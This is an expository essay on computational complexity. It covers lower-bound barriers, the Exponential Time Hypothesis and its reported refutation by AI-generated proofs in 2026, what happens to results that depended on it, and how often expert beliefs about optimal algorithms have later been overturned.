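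Both barriers give a reason for the long lack of strong lower bounds, whether or not such bounds are true. If the available techniques could not have succeeded, their failure is no evidence that fast methods exist. But neither directly explains why nobody had proved that ω is above 2, or that some natural problem needs n log n gates. Those bounds are far smaller than the ones Razborov and Rudich had in mind, and the circuit bound in OpenAI's November proof doesn't conflict with their theorem.

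In 2018, Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved a barrier that is closer to the matrix question. It concerns rank methods, a common way to prove that a task needs many multiplications. A rank method arranges the task's coefficients into a single large matrix so that each multiplication can add only a little to the matrix's rank, the number of independent rows. A high rank then means that the task needs many multiplications. The four researchers proved that no rank method can show that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes more than 8n² multiplications. This limit applies whether ω is 2 or 2.25, so rank methods could not show that ω is above 2 even if it were.

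## Limits that rest on an unproved assumption

Researchers can seldom prove that every method for a task is slow. They often prove the weaker claim that a fast method for the task would also give a fast method for another problem that people have long found hard. The resulting limit is called a conditional lower bound, because it holds only if the other problem is hard. Hundreds of published limits depend on a single assumption about a logic puzzle, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false.

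### How a reduction works

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Here is a small example with switches A, B and C:

- A is on, or B is on, or C is on.
- A is off, or B is off, or C is on.
- A is off, or B is on, or C is off.

We can write each of the nine phrases on a card, tie a string between two cards if they come from the same rule or contradict each other, as "A is on" and "A is off" do, and then look for three cards with no strings between them. Three such cards come from three different rules and can all be true together, so they describe a setting that obeys every rule. For example, "C is on" from the first two rules and "A is off" from the third work. Conversely, any setting that obeys every rule makes at least one card from each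 rule true, and picking one true card from each rule gives three cards with no strings between them.

3-SAT can be reduced to Independent Set, the problem of finding a given number of points in a network with no two connected. The reduction turns any fast method for Independent Set into a fast method for 3-SAT. So if 3-SAT has no fast method, Independent Set has none either.

The more a reduction enlarges the problem, the weaker the conclusion. A list of m rules gives 3m cards, so if 3-SAT needed 2^(m/10) steps (an invented figure), N cards would need about 2^(N/30) steps. Reductions to puzzles that can be drawn without crossing lines roughly square the size, so the exponent is only proportional to √N.

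Reductions also chain, so reducing Independent Set to a third problem gives a limit on that problem too. This is how one assumption came to support so many results. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers rely on ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. If the reductions are correct, each conclusion is at least as likely to be true as ETH. But 800 such papers are no more evidence for ETH than one, and they all lose their support if ETH is false.

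### ETH and its relatives

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that, for some constant ε above zero, no method solves 3-SAT with n switches in 2^(εn) steps. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. ETH allows much faster methods, such as one that takes 2^(0.4n) steps, but it doesn't allow methods that bring the fraction in the exponent arbitrarily close to zero.

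ETH is stated in terms of the number of switches, while the card reduction depends on the number of rules, and a puzzle can have far more rules than switches. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane dealt with this mismatch by proving a sparsification lemma, which shows how to split any puzzle into a manageable number of puzzles, each with a number of rules proportional to its number of switches.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that for every ε above zero, there is a rule length k for which no method takes only 2^((1 − ε)n) steps. If so, the advantage over trying every setting disappears as rules get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

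Researchers have used SETH to derive limits for tasks that already have fairly fast methods, including the attention step in transformers. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved such a limit for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for two texts of n letters each, and a method with a lower exponent would refute SETH.

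Two other common assumptions concern numbers and routes instead of logic puzzles. The 3SUM assumption is that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps. The all-pairs-shortest-paths assumption is that finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³ steps. Nobody has derived either from ETH, and refuting ETH isn't known to affect them.

### Why people believed ETH

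According to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL, understanding why people believe ETH and SETH requires knowing the existing techniques for solving such puzzles faster. One of the best known, Uwe Schöning's 1999 method, starts each round from a random setting, then repeatedly picks a broken rule and flips one of that rule's switches at random. If a good setting exists, a round of about 3n flips finds it with probability roughly (3/4)^n, so about (4/3)^n rounds are enough.

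Two decades of further work reduced the running time from about 1.334^n to about 1.307^n, or from about 2^(0.42n) to 2^(0.39n). The coefficient of n in the exponent fell, but it showed no sign of approaching zero.

ETH also fitted what people knew about other problems. One example is finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once on a map whose roads never cross. For a map with n points, the best known methods take 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c, and ETH implies that no method can bring c arbitrarily close to zero. Researchers found many other problems where an algorithm matched an ETH-based limit except for the constant. If ETH had been badly wrong, somebody might have found an algorithm that beat one of these limits.

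This was fairly good evidence by the test of the fifty searchers, but weaker than it looked. Many of these problems can be reduced to one another, so the failures on them are not fully independent. But people who work on maps and logic use different tools, so the combined search is broader than the search for 3-SAT algorithms alone.

In the 2019 essay *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, Ryan Williams of MIT, the best-known doubter, gave ETH a 70 percent chance of being true and SETH 25 percent. Two of his own theorems gave grounds for doubt, including a 2010 proof that even a slight improvement on exhaustive search for general circuits would lead to new lower bounds. People who expect to prove such lower bounds therefore have some reason to look for faster algorithms.

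His other theorem, from 2016, involves an all-knowing but untrustworthy helper who tells you how many settings obey every rule. Williams showed that the helper can supply a proof of this count that you can check in about 2^(n/2) steps, using random choices. The proof is a polynomial whose values give the count for each setting of the first half of the switches. You compute its value at one random point yourself, and a false polynomial will almost certainly give a different value there. The theorem disproves a version of SETH that allows such helpers. It shows that long rules don't always require 2^n steps, though it doesn't refute SETH itself.

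### Two refutations on one day

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that count the settings obeying every rule. If the count is above zero, a good setting exists, so the algorithms also solve 3-SAT. For any fixed rule length, both companies state a running time of at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The function that multiplies n in this exponent gets closer and closer to zero as n grows, which ETH forbids.

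*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main text's method with three switches, A, B and C, and two rules, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch B, one can't count the settings that obey each rule separately and multiply the counts.

OpenAI's method replaces B in the second rule with a blend of two switches, (1 − T) × B + T × C, where an "on" switch counts as 1 and T is an adjustable number. At T = 0 the rule is unchanged. At T = 1 it becomes "C or C", so the two rules no longer share a switch. The first rule then allows three settings of A and B, and the second allows one setting of C, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the total is 5 − 2T, which is usually not a count of anything. But if you know that the total is 3 at T = 1 and lies on a line with slope −2, you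 can follow the line back to T = 0 and get the right answer, 5.

With many switches, the line becomes a curve that bends many times. The algorithm calculates the curve's height and rates of change at several values of T, chosen so that the switches fall into nearly separate groups. Rules may still depend on a few summaries of another group, such as how many of its switches are on, and the algorithm must go through every combination of summaries. Smaller groups take less time to search but need more summaries, and most of the technical work goes into balancing the two.

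An appendix to OpenAI's preprint gets a better bound from a tensor network, in which tables of numbers sit at junctions and the wires between them carry shared labels. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) shows how to turn a puzzle into such a network. Each switch becomes a junction that forces all copies of the switch to agree, and each rule becomes a junction that checks whether the rule holds. Adding up the results over all possible labels gives the number of settings that satisfy every rule.

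Anthropic's algorithm also uses a tensor network (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). A wire connects every pair of the network's K junctions, and the labels at the two ends of each wire have to agree. The algorithm rewrites these agreement tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. It then merges junctions into groups and repeats the process.

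Each extra level of this process squares the number of junctions, K, and multiplies the running-time exponent per label bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K). Making the exponent ten times smaller therefore requires a log K a hundred times larger. This relationship explains both the square root in the running time and the slow rate of improvement.

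### What people have checked

Both companies said they had verified their proofs in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read the formal statement used in OpenAI's check and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time that would still refute ETH. He didn't judge the proof itself. GeekWeek reported at the time that no human had yet gone through all of the material.

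Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Williams, who doubted it, are organising an independent review. In *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview in The Standard, Williams said he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to make the discovery and explain the thinking behind it. Paturi said that a company's announcement "cannot substitute for the community's assessment."

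GeekWeek reports that academics had criticised OpenAI for choosing its own experts to prepare the paper. A 7 November news story was headlined *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still called both results claims on 3 December, and the organisers do not seem to have published a verdict by then.

Specialists describe the results differently in the meantime. Brunner and colleagues state flatly that ETH is false, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, writes "if the reported bounds hold". The evidence for a refutation is already strong, because the two proofs use different constructions and an error in one need not affect the other. But the results remain claims until the reviewers or other independent experts confirm them.

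### No gain on any real puzzle

Dias and Lima point out that OpenAI's preprint gives no value for C, so we can't tell from its bound alone how large a puzzle must be before the new algorithm is faster. With C = 3, for example, the stated running time drops below 2^n only once n passes roughly 10^126, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

Others have worked out the sizes from the details of the algorithms. Szeider compares OpenAI's two algorithms with exhaustive search, while Majdoddin compares Anthropic's with the best older methods.

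| Algorithm and puzzles | Finding | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Same as exhaustive search below | about 2^(10^10) switches |
| OpenAI, appendix | Same as exhaustive search below | 2^131,071 switches and rules |
| Anthropic, one rule per switch | Proved bound wins from | about 2^33,858 rules |
| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | Proved bound wins from | about 2^420 rules |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT puzzle | Estimated bound wins from | about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) switches |
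| The same, with Majdoddin's improvements | Estimated bound wins from | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) switches |

Majdoddin's preprint, written with Anthropic's Claude models, also derives a limit for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. Counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in the class can gain anything on 3-SAT in general below about 2^6000 switches, a number with about 1,800 digits. Better constants won't help, because the limit comes from how slowly the exponent falls as the network grows. Like the barriers for the laser method, this result doesn't rule out other techniques, and OpenAI's algorithm is already outside the class.

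ETH still fails, because it is a claim about what happens as n grows without limit, and for any positive fraction ε, the exponent in the new running time eventually drops below εn. For puzzles whose number of rules is proportional to the number of switches, OpenAI claims the slightly better exponent C × n / √(log n), with natural logarithms. Even if C were 1, that would fall below n/1000 only once n had more than 434,000 digits, and nobody has a puzzle of that size to solve.

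Practical solvers were already doing much better than the worst case. According to the MIT notes, they often solve real puzzles very efficiently, though they still fail on some. The same is true of other hard problems, because a limit on a problem in general doesn't prevent people from solving particular cases, even large ones. According to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in 2003, and by May 2004 other researchers had proved that no shorter one exists. The work took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

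NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the refutations don't directly break existing encryption either. Impagliazzo told AFP that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

### What falls and what survives

The reductions are still valid theorems, so a sufficiently fast method for Independent Set would still give a fast method for 3-SAT. If the refutations are correct, however, ETH is no longer a reason to think that no such method exists. The conclusions people drew from ETH may still be true, but they would need other support.

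Showing that such a conclusion is false generally requires a reduction in the opposite direction, which turns the task into a 3-SAT puzzle without enlarging it too much. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides one. Cluster Editing asks whether at most k changes to the links in a network can divide it into separate groups, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else. For more than a decade, the best known algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of k. The new reduction turns any fast 3-SAT algorithm into a fast one for Cluster Editing, so if ETH is false, that limit is false too.

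For other problems, nobody has found such a reduction. Suppose the points of a network form a grid with k rows and k columns, and we want to pick one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log k). Molter explains that the obvious ways of writing this as a logic puzzle need either rules that get longer as k grows or too many switches for the new algorithms to help.

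Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no method can reduce the exponent to n^0.99, or to any other fixed power of n below 1, where n is the puzzle's length. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by much less. For n = 2^1000, they divide it by about √1000, or 32, if we ignore constants and the log log factor. Reaching n^0.99 would require dividing it by 2^10, or 1,024, and the difference grows with n.

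Most of the old limits still hold under SH in a slightly weaker form. If a reduction turns a puzzle of size s into a task of size s^b, SH rules out any method for the task whose exponent is the task's size raised to a fixed power below 1/b. For Independent Set, b is 1, so SH rules out an exponent of N^0.99, and for the maps without crossing roads, b is 2, so it rules out n^0.49. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". NDTV reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, had told the magazine that around 50 of his papers could be affected.

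SH is too coarse to preserve every limit that followed from ETH. For the grid problem, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than k log k, but SH does not rule out one whose exponent is proportional to k. Szeider has therefore proposed assuming the old limit for this problem separately.

Molter prefers FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption about finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other. Under this assumption, no method can always find them in F(k) × n^c steps, where F can be any computable function but the power c must be the same for every k. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which could be true even if ETH is false. Molter shows that many of the old limits already follow from FPT ≠ W[1] by earlier work, and derives seven more. When based on this assumption, the limits rule out only methods for which one can compute how large the input must be to achieve a given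 saving.

Some consequences of SETH also follow from the assumption that puzzles with rules of unlimited length take about 2^n steps. The new algorithms need a fixed maximum rule length, and Brunner and colleagues note that they leave this assumption open. Backurs and Indyk's reduction works for rules of any length, so their limit on edit distance still follows if the assumption is true.

The faster algorithms may also lead to new limits. Williams's 2010 theorem connected faster searching with circuit lower bounds, and *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) already derives such bounds from the new counting methods.

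### The case for P ≠ NP

The conjecture that P ≠ NP is much weaker than ETH. It implies only that no method solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below some fixed power of the input length. For n = 2^1000, a method that took n³ steps would take 2^3000 steps, an exponent of 3,000. The new algorithms still have an exponent of about 2^1000 divided by 32, so they are far from showing that P = NP.

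Most specialists expect P ≠ NP, and Williams put the probability at 80 percent in his 2019 essay. The usual argument is that no one has found a fast method for any of the thousands of problems as hard as 3-SAT. These failures are again not fully independent evidence, because a fast method for any one of the problems would give a fast method for all of them.

Aaronson gave a better argument in a 2014 blog post, *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. If P = NP, there is no real boundary between the problems with known fast methods and the thousands that seem hard, and someone should have crossed it by accident. Instead, researchers keep finding fast algorithms for problems right next to ones proved NP-hard, but never for the NP-hard problems themselves.

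For example, in some puzzles each rule involves exactly three different switches, and only one of their eight combinations breaks it. A random setting of all the switches therefore obeys 7/8 of the rules on average, and a fast method can find a setting that does at least that well. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that a fast method guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 would imply P = NP, even if it only had to work on puzzles in which some setting obeys every rule.

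Something similar happens when we try to cover n items with as few sets as possible from a given list. If we always choose the set that covers the most new items, we need at most about ln n times the minimum number of sets, which is about 14 times for a million items. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that a fast method guaranteed to need at most 0.99 × ln n times the minimum would imply P = NP. If P = NP, it seems a strange coincidence that people have found fast methods that reach the limits in the hardness proofs but none that beat them.

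A sceptic can reply that the boundary is real but separates problems that simple methods can handle from problems that can encode every puzzle in NP. It would be in the same place if P = NP because of some enormously complicated algorithm that takes n^1000 steps, since nobody would find such an algorithm by accident while improving a method for covering items. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, has suggested that P may equal NP through methods that people will never know. On this view, Aaronson's argument, like a failed search, is mainly evidence against a simple fast method.

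The ETH result, if it holds, makes this reply more convincing. In one problem after another, algorithms had also stopped improving at the bounds derived from ETH, and for 27 years nobody beat those bounds by accident. The result would mean that the bounds were too high, though the methods that beat them are complicated and give no speedup at any input size people could use. It would also show that algorithms and hardness proofs can match closely for decades even when the assumption behind the proofs is false.

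But the match was wrong only about fine detail. Under SH, the old limits are still right apart from an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, whereas P = NP would make them wrong by almost the whole exponent. So it seems reasonable to become only slightly less confident that P ≠ NP. Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, a newsletter that relies partly on a chatbot's summary, reports that Williams said computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still expected P and NP to differ.

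Evidence on the other side came a month later. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each released a claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the conjecture for calculations with polynomials. Three separately written programs had accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result wouldn't prove P ≠ NP, but it would rule out one way for that conjecture to fail. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP equalled VNP, every problem in NP would have small circuits, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Root.cz also reports that after the November results Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

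## How often methods thought to be the best were beaten

Karatsuba's method overturned a limit that experts believed in, and the algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 would overturn another, ETH. But a list of such surprises, however long, doesn't show how often experts are surprised. Estimating that rate requires a sample chosen without regard to how the cases turned out, such as every problem in a set of textbooks or every entrant in a competition.

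### Counting methods in textbooks

In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had brought larger gains than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that the council's evidence came from a single kind of algorithm. For a broader sample, they chose 11 branches of computer science and took one textbook per decade from each, starting with the 1960s. This gave 57 books, because some branches had no early textbooks. They listed the problems that the books treated as important, dropped teaching exercises, and traced the history of the remaining 113 through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time.

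One of the 113 problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, Grenander had reduced this to n² and Michael Shamos had reduced it to n log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes about n steps. Nobody can improve on that growth rate, because any method has to read all n numbers.

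The average problem had 1.44 improvements after its first method, but they were very unevenly spread. For 14 percent of the problems, speed on large inputs grew by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Just under half had little or no speedup. Some problems in that group did get faster methods, but Sherry and Thompson did not count replacing one exponential method with another that was still far too slow to run.

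Progress has also slowed. According to Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021), researchers in the 1970s improved the best method for about a third of the problems known at the time, compared with 7 percent in the 2010s. To see whether the field was running out of things to improve, Liu looked up the best lower bound for each of the 113 problems. For 64 percent, it matched the best method apart from constant factors, and for another 15 percent the gap was small.

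Some of these matches depend on unproved assumptions. Liu counted NP-hard problems as matched, which assumes P ≠ NP, and about 15 percent of her lower bounds depend on that conjecture or on SETH. If we discard these, roughly half of the 113 problems still have a matching bound. At least one entry also looks wrong. Liu lists a SETH-based bound of n² for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network of pipes, but in 2022 Li Chen and colleagues published a method that takes almost linear time. Their result doesn't contradict SETH, because the n² bound comes from a paper about harder versions of the problem.

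For a textbook problem picked at random, the best known method is optimal about half the time or more. This could serve as the starting probability h in the formula for failed searches, but only for someone who hasn't yet checked whether a matching lower bound exists. The survey can't show how many of the problems without a matching bound have a faster method. Researchers found faster methods for seven percent of the 113 problems, or about eight, during the 2010s. Between 41 and 49 problems had no matching bound when the decade began, if we accept Liu's matches, so researchers improved on the best known method for at most about one in five of them.

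Memory use has changed even less than running time. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory*, extended the sample to 118 problems and found that for nearly 80 percent of them, no algorithm since the first had lowered the growth rate of memory use. But only 14 percent of the papers that introduced an algorithm analysed its memory use. The first algorithms may often have been optimal in memory use, or few people may have tried to improve on them.

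### How long conjectures stay open

Neither survey recorded what experts believed about the methods. Conjectures are closer to beliefs, since somebody had to state them. In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it checked again which mathematicians had settled. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that half were still open 117 years after someone posed them, a rate of about 6 percent settled per decade. She warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that unusually hard ones may be more famous.

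Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not reject a model in which conjectures are proved at a rate of 1 percent a year, but they thought the data too scarce for a meaningful conclusion. The number of mathematicians has grown so much that a century of waiting involves far more work around 2000 than it did around 1800.

These rates measure how quickly people settle questions, whichever way the answer goes. Measuring how often the expected answer was right requires predictions written down beforehand. David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 problems comes close, because he gave definite opinions on how they would turn out. According to the essayist Gwern, several of his expectations were wrong or questionable. But one man's list is a small sample, and many of the problems were too vague to score.

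### Three beliefs that failed

A hash table stores items in numbered slots and uses a scrambling rule to choose which slots to try for each item. In the simplest version the choices are effectively random, so adding an item takes about 1/δ tries when a share δ of the slots is free, or about 100 tries when 1 percent are free. In 1985 Andrew Yao proved that this version needs the fewest tries on average among tables that put each item in the first free slot they try and never move it. He conjectured that such tables also could not do much better than 1/δ tries on the slowest insertion.

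Forty years later, Martin Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul disproved the conjecture in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (2025). Their table has sections of shrinking size, each divided into small groups of slots. A new item tries one random group in each section and moves on if the group is full. The number of sections and the size of the groups both grow like log(1/δ), so the expected number of tries grows only like log²(1/δ). With one slot in 10,000 free, that is about 177 tries instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Krapivin began working on the problem as an undergraduate and hadn't heard of Yao's conjecture.

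**Shortest paths.** Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method finds the shortest route from one place to every other place on a map. It finishes the places in order of their distance from the start. With n places and a few roads at each, this takes about n log n steps. Researchers had a reason to think that nobody could do better. Dijkstra's method can sort n numbers if each number is made the length of a road from the starting point, and sorting by comparisons takes about n log n steps. *Single-Source Bottleneck Path Algorithm Faster than Sorting for Sparse Graphs* (2018) traces this argument to a 1987 paper by Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan.

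But the task is only to find the distances, not to list the places in order. In *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) present a method that handles places in batches without fully sorting them. It first explores a few steps outward from the places it has reached, then keeps track only of those that lead to many others. The factor log n falls to (log n)^(2/3), or from 20 to about 7 for a million places, but constant factors can easily cancel this saving. For maps on which every road runs both ways, Duan and others had already broken the barrier in 2023, and *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improves slightly on that result.

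The old argument does hold for a related problem, in which the places must be listed in order of distance. In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's method, with a suitable queue, is essentially optimal for that problem on every map.

**Unit distances.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid has many such pairs if the unit is a distance that occurs often in the grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. By using numbers with more such sums, Erdős got a total that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n but eventually falls below n^1.001, or any other fixed power above 1. He conjectured that the same upper limit holds for every arrangement. Nobody found a better arrangement for 80 years, but nobody came close to proving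 the conjecture either. The best upper bound, from 1984, was about n^(4/3).

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a better arrangement. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) confirm the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which gives a shorter version of the proof that they checked themselves. The proof uses a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Will Sawin then worked out the exponent as 1.014114, according to Senger (2026) in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. For n = 10^100 points, n^1.014114 is only about 26 times n, leaving aside an unknown constant. Senger had tried between 2015 and 2021 to show that the exponent of 4/3 in the upper bound is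 too high, but got stuck.

According to *Surprises in Mathematics and Theory* (2009), a post on a complexity theory blog, conventional wisdom can be wrong when it relies on small or special cases, false analogies, or a hope that the world is simple. The sorting barrier was a false analogy, and Yao extended a theorem about averages to the worst case. Each belief had some support, but in all three cases the best proved lower bound (upper bound for unit distances) did not rule out the discovery.

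### A competition with known entrants

A cryptographic scheme is secure only if attackers have no fast method for breaking it, so every new scheme relies on nobody finding one. In December 2017 the US standards institute NIST published 69 proposals for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Because the list was public from the start, anyone can count the schemes that survived as easily as those that failed.

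| Date | Schemes out of 69 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 8 attacked | Bernstein and Lange |
| End of 2018 | at least 22 attacked | 35C3 |
| November 2023 | about 33 broken | Bernstein |

The first count comes from *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020), and the second from a talk at the hacker conference 35C3 (2018). The third, 48 percent, comes from Bernstein (2023), who counts a scheme as broken if its smallest version is known to be easier to break than AES-128, a standard cipher. The criteria differ, so the comparison is rough. About a third of the schemes were found to have problems within a year or so. Over the next five years, so were about 11 of the remaining 47, or roughly 5 percent a year.

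Rainbow and SIKE were among the schemes broken later. In early 2022, Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a 2005 signature scheme that was by then a NIST finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer, shortly after NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997, 14 years older than the design SIKE was based on. Both schemes had survived more than four years of a competition in which a successful attack could establish a researcher's reputation.

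Expert selection didn't obviously help. Bernstein found that 25 percent of the schemes still unbroken at the end of the first round were later broken, while 36 percent of those NIST picked for the second round are now broken. NIST also considered speed and size, which may have favoured riskier designs.

Many of the entrants were new, and attackers could concentrate on a few specified sizes. The entrants' failure rate is therefore a poor guide to problems like sorting or matrix multiplication, which people had studied for half a century, but a better guide to recent claims that something is hard. Such claims seem most likely to fail in the first year, when attackers find the easy mistakes.

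### What the polls add

Nobody can yet check whether the belief that P ≠ NP is correct, but polls have recorded how many researchers hold it. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers three times. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* reports that 61 percent believed P ≠ NP in 2002, 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. Among those he calls experts, meaning people known to have thought seriously about the problem, the share was 99 percent in 2019.

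The rise comes mostly from people no longer saying that they don't know, rather than from growing confidence. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents said they didn't know. Gasarch collected answers by email for the first two polls and used an online form with fixed choices for the third, in which all 124 respondents picked a side. Among those who chose between P ≠ NP and P = NP, 87 percent chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 91 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019.

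Respondents were less sure about particular problems. Sixty-two percent of the experts said an ordinary computer can't factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and 31 percent said it can. Tom Wong thought a fast method was unlikely because so much effort had gone into looking for one. Peter Shor, who discovered a fast factoring method for quantum computers, didn't see why there shouldn't be one for ordinary computers.

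Polls like these could show how far to trust expert confidence if researchers held them on many questions and later compared the answers with the outcomes. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) notes that there is little opinion data on other problems. In Gasarch's 2019 poll, Paul Beame suggested asking people about ETH and SETH, and Gasarch promised to do so next time if someone reminded him. If he had asked in 2019, the October 2026 results might now provide a rare test of a recorded majority opinion.

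Without such records, people have to reconstruct what experts believed after learning the answer. *Guessing the Truth* (2010) recalls that most of its author's colleagues wrongly expected a class of problems called nondeterministic logspace not to be closed under complement, meaning that swapping a problem's yes and no answers could take it out of the class. It also admits that he worked hard on a lower bound that David Barrington's theorem showed to be false. Such memories are useful, but people probably remember surprises better than correct guesses.

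### Beliefs that held

Many beliefs turned out to be right. Yao's 1985 theorem on the average speed of hash tables confirmed a widely discussed conjecture by Jeffrey Ullman. *Incremental Open Addressing Has No Time-Space Tradeoff* (2026) recounts that Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi had confirmed a special case in 1978. Yao's paper also stated another conjecture, which later failed. Most people correctly expected four colours to be enough for any map, as *Guess Which Way* (2024) recalls.

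Comparing a list of proved conjectures with a list of refuted ones doesn't give a success rate. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, list conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960, such as the Weil conjectures, posed in 1949 and proved by 1973. *Disproved Conjectures* lists refuted ones but warns that mathematicians had not necessarily believed them. The compilers used different rules, and neither list includes conjectures that are still open.

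News coverage makes the problem worse, because a student refuting a forty-year-old conjecture gets headlines and another year without a faster method than merge sort doesn't. So anyone who estimates from memory how often experts are wrong will probably guess too high.

Researchers' choice of problems creates a bias in the opposite direction. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has criticised his colleagues for putting their effort into proving old conjectures. If few people look for counterexamples, false beliefs last longer, and the record makes experts look more reliable than they are.

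AI systems are changing which problems get attention. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), early users looked for problems with plenty of data, where a computer could build an object and measure how good it was. This approach is better suited to finding constructions, such as point sets and algorithms, that refute a claimed limit than to proving that no such construction exists. A run of AI refutations could therefore reflect the choice of problems as much as the unreliability of the old beliefs.

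Companies also announce successes more readily than failures. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI credited its Astra model with ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three Erdős problems, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model tried. We can for AlphaProof Nexus, another AI system, which by May 2026 had settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems that people had translated into a formal language, or about 2.5 percent.

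### Which base rate to use

No sample here measures how often experts confidently considered a method optimal and somebody later found a faster one. The data support only narrower rates, which apply to different kinds of claims. For a well-studied problem with a gap between its bounds, the textbook survey suggests at most a one-in-five chance that somebody will lower the growth rate within a decade. For a new hardness claim, the NIST competition suggests about a one-in-three chance that somebody will find a serious weakness in the first year, and about a one-in-twenty chance in each later year.

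Both rates count only the faster methods that were found, so they give a minimum for how many existed. Humans found almost all of them, so the rates may be too low once AI systems do much of the searching.

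## Mathematical arguments for limits on AI

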